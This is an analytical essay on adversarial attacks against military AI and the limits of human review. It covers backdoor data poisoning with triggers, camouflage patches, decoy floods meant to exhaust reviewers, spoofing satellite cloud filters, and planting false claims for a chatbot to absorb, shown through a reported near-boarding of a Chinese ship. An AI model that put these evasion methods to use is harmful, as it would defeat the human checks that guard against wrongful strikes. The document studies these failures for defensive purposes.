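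Conti's legal argument rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without acknowledging the American role. The law requires a written presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti argues that data poisoning fits this definition, with an intelligence agency leading and the Pentagon supporting, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. He also relies on a Pentagon manual that allows defence intelligence agencies to gain access to foreign military technology. This part of his argument is weaker, because permission to read an opponent's data does not obviously include permission to corrupt it.

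Title 50 also settles only who in Washington may approve an operation. It does not settle whether secretly altering another country's computers in peacetime violates that country's sovereignty, a question on which governments disagree. Conti acknowledges that the law of armed conflict does not formally bind such operations outside a conflict, but recommends following its principles anyway. Distinction would mean corrupting only military systems. Proportionality would mean limiting the trigger to clearly military situations, so that the fault does not later harm civilians excessively. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage, and on this point he corrects the claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification", because it could only make misidentification statistically more likely.

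These principles are hard to follow in practice. Public data sets and shared models are the easiest to poison, but hospitals, companies and allies use them too. Reaching only a military model requires someone like the engineer, which Conti calls the most difficult and risky method. Narrow triggers look possible for language models, since the models Souly and colleagues tested mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger. A vision model may not be as precise about a marking seen through haze. If it confused an ambulance with an American tank, the result could be an attack on the ambulance.

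Conti concedes several other risks. An opponent may keep using a system it knows is faulty, and may blame the United States if that system kills civilians. Others can use the same methods against American software, which Conti considers especially vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. The attacker also cannot safely check whether a backdoor still works after the opponent retrains its model.

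Conti also hopes that poisoning will undermine the opponent's confidence in AI and push him back to slower human decisions. But the opponent will lose confidence only if he suspects that something is wrong, and then he will look for the backdoor. An attacker who wants to use the backdoor on the first day of a war needs the opponent to keep trusting the software until then.

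## Why most machine output goes unreviewed

An opponent who hides a launcher from a detector succeeds only if no person opens the image and notices the launcher. Intelligence agencies do not publish what share of their software's output people check, so outsiders can only compare the amount of data with the number of people who could look at it.

### More images than people can open

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) does not publish how many images it collects each day. But Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told Congress in March that a web service had supplied more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025. The service has over 400,000 users, so each received an average of about two images a day. The total may count the same image many times if many people downloaded it.

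An estimate from the satellite company Maxar is a better guide to the workload. In 2022 its chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images that Maxar's satellites took in a single day. The number of analysts needed to keep up would be

$$85\times365\approx31{,}000 .$$

NGA has a little over 15,000 staff, who also have many other images and jobs to handle. Maxar sells image analysis as well as images, so it had a reason to make the task sound hopeless. But even if analysts worked ten times as fast as Maxar assumed, its 2022 images alone would occupy 3,100 of them.

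The gap is likely to widen. NGA's director told Congress in April that the agency's data intake would more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026), which is growth of at least 20% a year from 2026. Meanwhile, the agency is rebuilding its workforce after cuts in 2025 (Defense One, *Want to join NGA?*, 2026).

Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that computer vision helped analysts get through 40% more images in a year. But the software also influences which images they open. In June 2026, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who helps run NGA's operations, said that computer vision runs first and helps an analyst "to know which images to look at", according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*.

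The software also produces too many detections for people to check. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, mentioned "the millions of detects we get a day". If there are two million a day, checking each for two minutes would take almost 67,000 hours, or more than 8,300 people on eight-hour shifts. Whitworth said that the agency also uses AI to help sift these detections. The first model may therefore detect a launcher correctly, but a second program may rank that detection so low that nobody opens it.

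Text also adds to the amount of material to review. In a court declaration in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that a version of xAI's Grok used in Maven processed nearly two billion tokens (word fragments) a day, the equivalent of up to six million pages. At a page a minute for eight hours, one person can read 480 pages a day, so reading six million would take 12,500 people. The total probably includes the model's source documents as well as its answers, but a reviewer needs both to check an answer.

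Surveillance data often went unreviewed before AI. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched any of the footage. Software now examines much of the material that people would have ignored and finds objects they would have missed. But a careful staff officer who would treat an empty part of the map as unknown if nobody had looked at it may treat it as clear once software has searched it and found nothing.

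The software's choice of images also affects how it improves. Baker said NGA feeds analysts' observations back into its AI systems. If analysts mostly open images in which the software found something, most of their corrections will concern false alarms. They can't correct the software for missing a launcher unless somebody finds it another way.

NGA's published measures of success mostly cover speed and output. Markham reported that Maven had cut the time to detect an object by as much as 80%, and that automated tools did about 30% of basic analytic work. Neither figure shows how many detections a person looked at or how many objects the software missed.

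### A thousand decisions an hour

The widely repeated figure of 1,000 Maven targeting recommendations an hour appears to come from an Army goal for human decisions. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that Army leaders were trying to use Maven to meet a "new vision" in which units make a thousand good decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". He did not say that the software had reached that rate.

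Two products with similar names add to the confusion. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes NGA Maven, which analyses images, from Maven Smart System. Markham's count of more than 30,000 users in March 2026 covers only NGA Maven.

The reported rates in war are much lower than 1,000 an hour. CSIS says that Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that the total had reached about 12,000, but cautioned that the pace was not necessarily the result of AI. She had earlier reported that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000, or about 208 an hour.

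The Army's goal would still leave some time for checking. Whitworth said a targeting team of 20 at Fort Bragg had matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In 2024 Manson reported that a targeting officer estimated he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, and 30 without it, or one every two minutes. But all these rates cover only targets that a person or a machine has already put forward.

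### Intelligence without a human author

Some intelligence now reaches its readers without a person having worked on it. Freedberg (2025) reports that NGA had begun to label such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows whether software interpreted the image or sent out the result. Whitworth announced the label in June 2025 and said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed this information so they could ask further questions.

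That September, Politico reported that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. It is unclear whether this happened on schedule, or how it would differ from the products Whitworth had already described. Markham and Bredenkamp did not mention such products in their written testimony in March and April 2026. In June, Baker still described an analyst working out what an image meant after the software had processed it.

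A label helps a reader who doubts a report, but it doesn't alert anyone to a launcher that the software missed. Whitworth acknowledged that people may need to double-check the software's work in targeting, warning and navigation.

### A million image tiles

An invented example shows how much less work it takes to catch a false object than a hidden one. Suppose that software divides a day's satellite images into 1,000,000 small squares, or tiles, and that 100 of them contain a launcher. The detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tiles. The number of alerts is

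$$100\times0.95+999{,}900\times0.001\approx95+1{,}000=1{,}095 ,$$

and the share that are real is

$$\frac{95}{1{,}095}\approx9\% .$$

A detector that wrongly flags only one empty tile in a thousand still produces more than ten false alarms for every launcher it finds, because empty tiles are so common. At two minutes per alert, checking each day's alerts takes 36.5 hours, which five people on eight-hour shifts can cover.

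The other 998,905 tiles include the five launchers that the detector missed. At ten seconds per tile, checking them would take

$$\frac{998{,}905\times10}{3{,}600}\approx2{,}775\ \text{hours},$$

or about 350 people on eight-hour shifts. Among the alerts, reviewers confirm a launcher for every 23 minutes of work. Among the rejected tiles, they would need 555 hours per launcher, even if they never overlooked one. Apart from random spot checks, nobody has much reason to open these tiles.

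Suppose the opponent hides some launchers with one of the methods described earlier, so the detector finds only 50 instead of 95. The number of alerts falls from 1,095 to 1,050. If false alarms are independent, their daily number has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx32$, so a drop of 45 or more would happen by chance about one day in 13. In practice, false alarms probably vary more because weather and light affect many tiles at once. Reviewers could not infer the attack from the length of the queue.

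Analysts would notice that they were confirming fewer launchers. But launchers also disappear from view when they drive into a garage or leave the area, and analysts could even take the drop as good news.

A short-staffed defender can also make hiding easier by raising the threshold, the score a detection needs to produce an alert. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 1,000 to 200 and launchers found from 95 to 80. Reviewers then finish in a little over nine hours, but missed launchers rise from five to 20. A higher threshold also makes weak camouflage more useful. A printed sheet that lowers a vehicle's score from 0.9 to 0.67 hides it at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

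### Decoys that fill the queue

An opponent can also leave his launchers in plain view and overload the reviewers. If he adds decoys that produce 5,000 alerts, the queue grows to 6,095 alerts and takes about 203 hours to clear.

| Situation | Alerts | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,095 | 9% | 36.5 hours |
| Opponent hides launchers | 1,050 | 5% | 35 hours |
| Opponent adds decoys | 6,095 | 1.6% | 203 hours |

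Suppose the defender has six reviewers, who work 48 hours a day between them. They have time to spare without decoys, but with the decoys they can open only 1,440 alerts a day. If they choose alerts at random, they will see about 22 of the 95 detected launchers. The other 73 stay in the queue, which grows by 4,655 alerts every day. If the reviewers try to open everything, they have 28 seconds per alert.

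Sorting the queue by score may not help, because a good inflatable launcher can score as high as a real one. For the same reason, raising the threshold may remove more real launchers than decoys.

One hundred decoys could produce 5,000 alerts if satellites and drones photographed each of them 50 times. The defender can group all alerts from the same place and check them once, leaving 100 checks that one person can finish in less than half a day. The opponent then has to keep moving the decoys, which takes fuel and people, or use something cheaper that looks different each time. A sudden fivefold rise in alerts is also a sign that something is wrong, whereas a launcher that vanishes from the queue gives no such sign. But reviewers cannot tell from the rise which alerts to open first.

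In 2022 Benjamin Tag and colleagues coined the term "dual denial of decision" for attacks that exhaust both the computers and the people in a team. An opponent might feed the software inputs that take unusually long to process while flooding reviewers with cases to settle. The two problems make each other worse, because late results leave less time for review. Tag and colleagues described possible attacks but did not measure how real reviewers would cope.

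There is still little evidence on this. *Position* (2025), which calls for more research on people who work with AI, argues that studies of adversarial attacks have focused on fully automated systems and neglected how an attacker might exploit human behaviour. The million-tile example shows how much work an attacker can create, but only an experiment with analysts could show when they would start to skip alerts or approve them without looking.

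### Images that never leave the satellite

The rejected tiles in the example at least still exist. NGA stored more than 290 petabytes in the cloud in 2025, according to Whitworth, so an analyst who gets a tip about a launcher may be able to find it in older images. The analyst can't do this if the satellite discarded the image in orbit.

A satellite's radio link limits how many pictures it can send down. Clouds cover roughly two thirds of the Earth at any moment, so operators can save much of this capacity by having a small model on board discard cloudy images. The European Space Agency tested this on Φ-sat-1, a small satellite launched in 2020, and its successor, Φ-sat-2, launched in 2024, also carries a cloud detector. In 2025 NASA used CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite, to test looking ahead along its orbit and skipping pictures that clouds would block. These are civilian missions,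 and governments seldom reveal what their reconnaissance satellites filter out.

In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) added a computed pattern to cloudless scenes, which made the detector more likely to report clouds. A satellite that sends down only clear images might then discard the whole scene, including every object the opponent had not camouflaged.

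Cloud detectors also use light that people cannot see, such as infrared, because clouds stand out better in some of these bands. Du and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this with a pattern that imitates cloud in the bands that matter most to the detector but blends into the ground in visible light. Someone looking at an ordinary colour photograph of the site might then notice nothing unusual.

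Building such a pattern on the ground would be much harder than adding it to an image. The opponent would need enough material to cover many pixels, with the right brightness in every band. In the simulated city, the printed patch worked well when it spanned at least 47 pixels. If a cloud pattern needed the same number, it would have to be 470 metres across for a camera with pixels 10 metres wide. That might be possible around a fixed missile base, but not for a launcher on the move. A smaller pattern would work against a sharper camera, but an analyst would see it in more detail whenever an image got through.

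An attack on the satellite's filter would also leave the performance figures for the software on the ground unchanged. Suppose that the filter normally keeps 98% of the images that contain a launcher, and that the detector on the ground finds 95% of the launchers it receives. Together they find

$$0.98\times0.95\approx93\% .$$

If the opponent tricks the filter into discarding half of the images it would have kept, the combined rate falls to

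$$0.49\times0.95\approx47\% .$$

Engineers who test the ground detector on images that reach them will still measure 95%.

Weather reports can provide an independent check on a cloud filter. If a weather satellite shows clear sky over a base that an imaging satellite keeps reporting as cloudy, the operator knows that the filter has failed, though the failure may be accidental. The imaging satellite could also send down a tiny copy of every image it discards. Shrinking an image from 10,000 by 10,000 pixels to 100 by 100 leaves 0.01% of the pixels, which is enough to recognise thick cloud but not a launcher.

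A filter that keeps only anomalies, the kind Danks discusses in IEEE Spectrum, is harder to check than one that discards cloudy images. A weather satellite can confirm the cloud, but no outside record shows whether a discarded scene was ordinary. Saving a thumbnail of each discarded scene would not help either, because the anomaly may be a single vehicle, too small to make out.

### Checking only what leads to action

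Supporters of these systems can reply that people don't have to check every output, because few lead to action. CSIS makes a version of this argument, saying that AI flags objects of interest so that analysts can concentrate on what matters most. For strikes, this argument is reasonable. An extra ten minutes of review for each of the United States' 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war would have taken about 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, it would take 104 people. Both are small numbers for a large military, although the reviewers would need the right training and the strikes would have to wait for them.

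This kind of review works against decoys, because someone looks at each one before an aircraft takes off. A hidden launcher never becomes a target, but missing it can still affect a commander's decisions. The commander may send a convoy along a road because the map shows nothing beside it, and that decision depends on thousands of tiles in which the software found nothing.

Staff could start from the commander's decision and look at every image it depends on, including those without detections, rather than choosing which detections to check. Suppose a convoy will travel 50 kilometres and the danger comes from launchers within one kilometre of the road on either side. That area is 100 square kilometres, or 400 tiles if each tile is 500 metres square. At ten seconds per tile, one person could look at them all in about 67 minutes.

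Such a search is practical only for a small area and only while the images are fresh. If the launchers could threaten the convoy from anywhere in a province of 50,000 square kilometres, one person would need about 556 hours to check all 200,000 tiles. Seventy people could finish in a day, but a launcher that moves every few hours may by then be on a road that someone has already searched.

Another sensor can narrow the search. If a radio receiver picks up transmissions from a launcher's crew near a particular village, an analyst has a reason to open the few tiles around it, even though the image software found nothing there. The opponent can remove this clue by ordering radio silence, or create false ones by transmitting near many villages, which gives analysts more empty tiles to search.

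## What human reviewers catch and miss

An analyst who opens the right image still has to notice that the software got it wrong. Danks assumed in IEEE Spectrum that this would be the easy part, because people are "strongly robust" to attacks on AI. Experiments mostly support him for ordinary photographs when people have time to look. His claim is much weaker for radar images and map symbols, and for people who see the software's answer before forming their own.

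### Altered photographs

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether image changes computed to fool software also fool people. They showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, and followed each picture with flashing patterns that interrupted the brain's processing of it. Participants pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The team computed each change against ten models at once, since a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the models' input to imitate the human eye. Pixel values could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is visible but generally too little to mislead someone who can look for longer.

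As a control, some pictures had the computed change added upside down, so that it kept its strength and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. This control hardly affected the models. In the cat-and-dog test, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate with the altered pictures than with clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same numbers of participants, probably the same data. In that report, errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results, was 0.66, a moderate effect.

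Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that fit neither answer, such as an aeroplane when the choices were cat and dog. The computed change pushed people towards the team's chosen answer, but the effect was significant only when they answered quickly.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. In a cat-and-dog test with 50 people, errors rose from 8.9% with the control to 13.5% with the altered pictures, possibly in part because such strong changes hide details. Three larger experiments, with almost 400 people each, used weaker changes. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. They picked the version that the models favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. With the smallest change in one of these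 experiments, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time ($d\approx0.2$), compared with 85.3% for a neural network that the team had not used to compute the change.

People made few errors when the team asked what a single picture showed, which is closer to an analyst's job of deciding whether an image contains a launcher. An analyst comparing two faint smudges is doing something more like the paired-picture task, but a shift of two points would matter little given the ordinary uncertainty in that comparison. Both teams also edited the image files directly, which an opponent in the field usually can't do.

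A reviewer can recognise an object without recognising the attack on the software. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often guess how a machine will mislabel an altered picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) controlled for the choice of pictures and answers and found that agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance. Analysts therefore can't be expected to work out that a patch has stopped the software from detecting a launcher, so they have to notice the unmarked launcher themselves.

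### Radar images and map symbols

Few people have learned to read radar images, which are much less familiar than pictures of cats. In a SAR image, a large flat roof can look black because it reflects the pulse away, while a small metal corner looks bright. Tall objects seem to lean towards the radar because their tops are nearer and their echoes arrive first. If a vehicle turns by a few degrees, its bright spots can move or disappear. A reflector that adds one more bright spot is therefore less obviously wrong than a turtle labelled as a rifle. Neither Elsayed's nor Veerabadran's team tested trained analysts or radar images.

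After sensor fusion, a reviewer may see no image. The Patriot air-defence system, according to MIT Technology Review, shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator can check whether the speed, height and course make sense for the object each icon represents. This would catch a launcher moving at 200 kilometres an hour, but not two plausible tracks with their identities swapped. To find that error, the operator has to check the original sensor data, if the system has kept it.

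### Automation bias and vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a decoy. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by skipping an image that contains a hidden launcher.

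Reliable software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An opponent who saves an attack for the first day of a war benefits from the software's earlier accuracy.

Attention also fades when people search without a machine's advice. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on wartime radar work, and found that they missed more jumps after the first half hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the earlier example of a million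 image tiles, people searching the rejected tiles would probably miss some of the five launchers even if they opened every tile.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

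People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. When the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, participants changed their answers more often after advice from a human than from an AI.

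A changed answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice may have been right. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. Among those who did badly in practice, nearly 70% of the changes made by people with the most AI background corrected a wrong answer, compared with about half for people with little.

### West Point cadets

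Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main test used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for factors such as age, sex, practice score and AI background, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of rounds with wrong AI advice, and civilians in 18.2%.

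The paper also gives unadjusted rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which it describes as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The totals do not fit that description. The cadets did $236\times5=1{,}180$ easier rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice:

$$1{,}180\times0.44\approx519 .$$

This almost equals the 516 rounds in the comparison, although random advice would have contradicted the cadets in only about half of them. The lower rates therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI was right or agreed with the participant. The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, because many participants had probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to reject.

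Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers ($0.083/0.77$) and 35% of the civilians' ($0.182/0.52$). The gap may come from military training, skill at the task or the kind of person West Point admits. The civilian survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

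Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, the cadets were students, not working intelligence analysts. They always gave their own answer before hearing the AI's, whereas an analyst may open an image that the AI has already marked with a yellow box. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are the errors an opponent tries to cause by hiding a launcher.

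### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft by accident, with no adversarial attack involved. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated how this happened.

In March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British accident summary, quoted by The Register (2004), found that the Americans had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radar missile. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had been classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

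The official explanations differed. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, and said the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed their procedures. The British report, as summarised by The Register, also cited an inexperienced crew that relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped identify the Tornado.

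The Defense Science Board found that the identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that poor links with other air-defence systems could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles among 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

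According to the Board, Patriot batteries may have had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If they had one million, shooting down two aircraft would be an error rate of 0.0002%. But Patriots engaged the nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the 11 targets were friendly. A crew could have seen the software classify thousands of aircraft correctly and still have had good reason to doubt its next missile warning.

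The Board recommended more control for operators, along with better identification and situational awareness. More control alone might not have saved the Tornado, because a crew free to hold fire still needs a reason to think the icon is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's own investigation supports a narrower version, in which the system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. In both versions, people under stress trusted their own mistaken judgement over correct data.

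### Time, independent evidence and authority to refuse

Reviewers need enough time to examine the evidence. In the experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, people who saw a picture for a fraction of a second made errors that they would mostly have avoided with a longer look. But more time would not help a reviewer who sees only a false icon and not the image behind it.

Reviewers also need evidence that is unaffected by the software's error. The original photograph is enough to expose a printed patch, but exposing a false radar echo requires data from another sensor.

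Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. The cadets could reject the AI's advice without consequences. A Patriot crew that rejected a warning of a missile aimed at its own radar would have risked their lives. A targeting officer may be formally free to refuse but have to explain each refusal to a commander who wants more strikes.

Witnesses raised similar points on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, mentions growing concern about the erosion of "meaningful human control". In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the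 control." Mysyshyn said the person making the final decision may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the software's recommendation. She added that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

Her remark about the button is sound whatever the error rate, because a log of approvals records who approved a strike and when, but not whether that person looked at anything besides the recommendation or could have refused it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made the related point that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether investigators can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He also warned that small changes in the input of statistical AI can greatly change its output, which adversarial attacks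 exploit.

Oliverio reports expert judgement and examples from the hearing, but no measurements of how often reviewers catch errors. The discussion centred on strikes, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force applies to weapon systems, so neither helps much when a launcher is missing from the map.

### When people and software do better together

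Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and evidence of the bias was much weaker in the other studies with similar conditions. An experienced imagery analyst looking for launchers may therefore be less prone to the bias than online workers.

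Experts and software can also do better together than either does alone. *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang et al., 2016) compared a model with a pathologist on lymph node slides from a contest. Given one slide with cancer and one without, the model ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 7.5% of the time and the pathologist 3.4%. Combining their scores cut this to 0.5%, because the pathologist had judged the slides independently and the two often made different mistakes. A 2017 *JAMA* paper on the contest reports that the pathologist took about 30 hours over 129 slides, or 14 minutes each, compared with the Maven targeting officer's estimate of 45 seconds per target.

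Such gains are not typical. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A successful attack can make the AI worse than the reviewer, even if it is normally better. In the case of the Chinese ship, a late human check prevented the boarding.

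A simple calculation shows why a reviewer's value depends on whether there is an attack. Let $p$ be the share of the software's answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and $o$ the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Together they are right with probability

$$A=p(1-o)+(1-p)c .$$

Suppose that a reviewer corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of right answers.

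| Situation | Software alone | Software and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 93.25% |
| Attack | 50% | 77.5% |

In peacetime this reviewer makes the results slightly worse, because the software makes few errors and the reviewer wrongly changes some of its many correct answers. A manager who looked only at peacetime tests might therefore remove the reviewer, even though the same person would raise accuracy by 27.5 points under attack, assuming they still caught 60% of the errors. The reviewer could catch more than that when a patch leaves the launcher in plain view, but only in the images they open. They could catch almost none of the errors caused by an inflatable launcher or a false radar echo.

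## What a false picture does to commanders and allies

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from a false intelligence report an analyst had written with a chatbot's help. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people.

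### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and asked the chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer as a formal intelligence report and sent it to others. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that military decision-makers are used to relying on documents in that format.

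Commanders began planning an interception. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

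Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes an unnamed Defense Department official, who declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". That statement neither confirms nor denies the story. Many other outlets have repeated the story, but they rely on CNN's four sources and add no independent confirmation.

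CNN's sources described a mistake, and there is no public evidence of an attack. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the CNN report, cites one source as saying that there had been other "hallucinations", or made-up answers, since AI tools began spreading through the government. Several sources said that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough, a form of automation bias.

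### How an attacker could use the same route

An opponent could try to cause a report like this one by planting a false claim about a ship's cargo on a website, or in a radio message for the Americans to intercept. Each later step would help to hide where the claim came from. Once a chatbot mixes the claim with secret signals, a reader may trust it as much as the signals. Putting the chatbot's answer into a standard format can remove any doubts it expressed. If other analysts then cite the report, their own reports can look like independent support for it.

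The check that stopped the boarding would also work less well against an attack. Officials could expose the chatbot's mistake by comparing its answer with the underlying intelligence. If an opponent had planted the claim in that intelligence, officials would have found a document that agreed with the report and would have had to ask who wrote that document.

An attacker would have little control over the result, however. He can't choose what an analyst asks or which documents the software retrieves, and he might have to plant many claims before one reached a commander. A country that wanted the United States to clash with China might still try, because false web pages cost almost nothing to make.

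It is unclear why officials rechecked the report. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* says there is no information on which checks the report went through before reaching the people preparing the operation. An armed boarding of a Chinese ship is unusual enough for somebody to ask to see the evidence, but a false report that only sent a patrol aircraft to the wrong part of the sea might never be rechecked.

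### When everyone has the same false picture

The ship report misled many readers at once because they all relied on one analyst's work. The same can happen when several headquarters rely on one model or one feed. Suppose that five headquarters each have a 10% chance of missing a hidden launcher. If they use separate sensors and models and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

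$$0.1^5=0.00001,$$

or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the output of a single model, the chance is 1 in 10. The officers will then also agree with each other that there is no launcher, and may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, points out in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) that a force with several AI systems is likely to run them all on the same base model, so an attacker could affect the whole fleet with one backdoor. Such sharing is growing. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US military personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, within five months.

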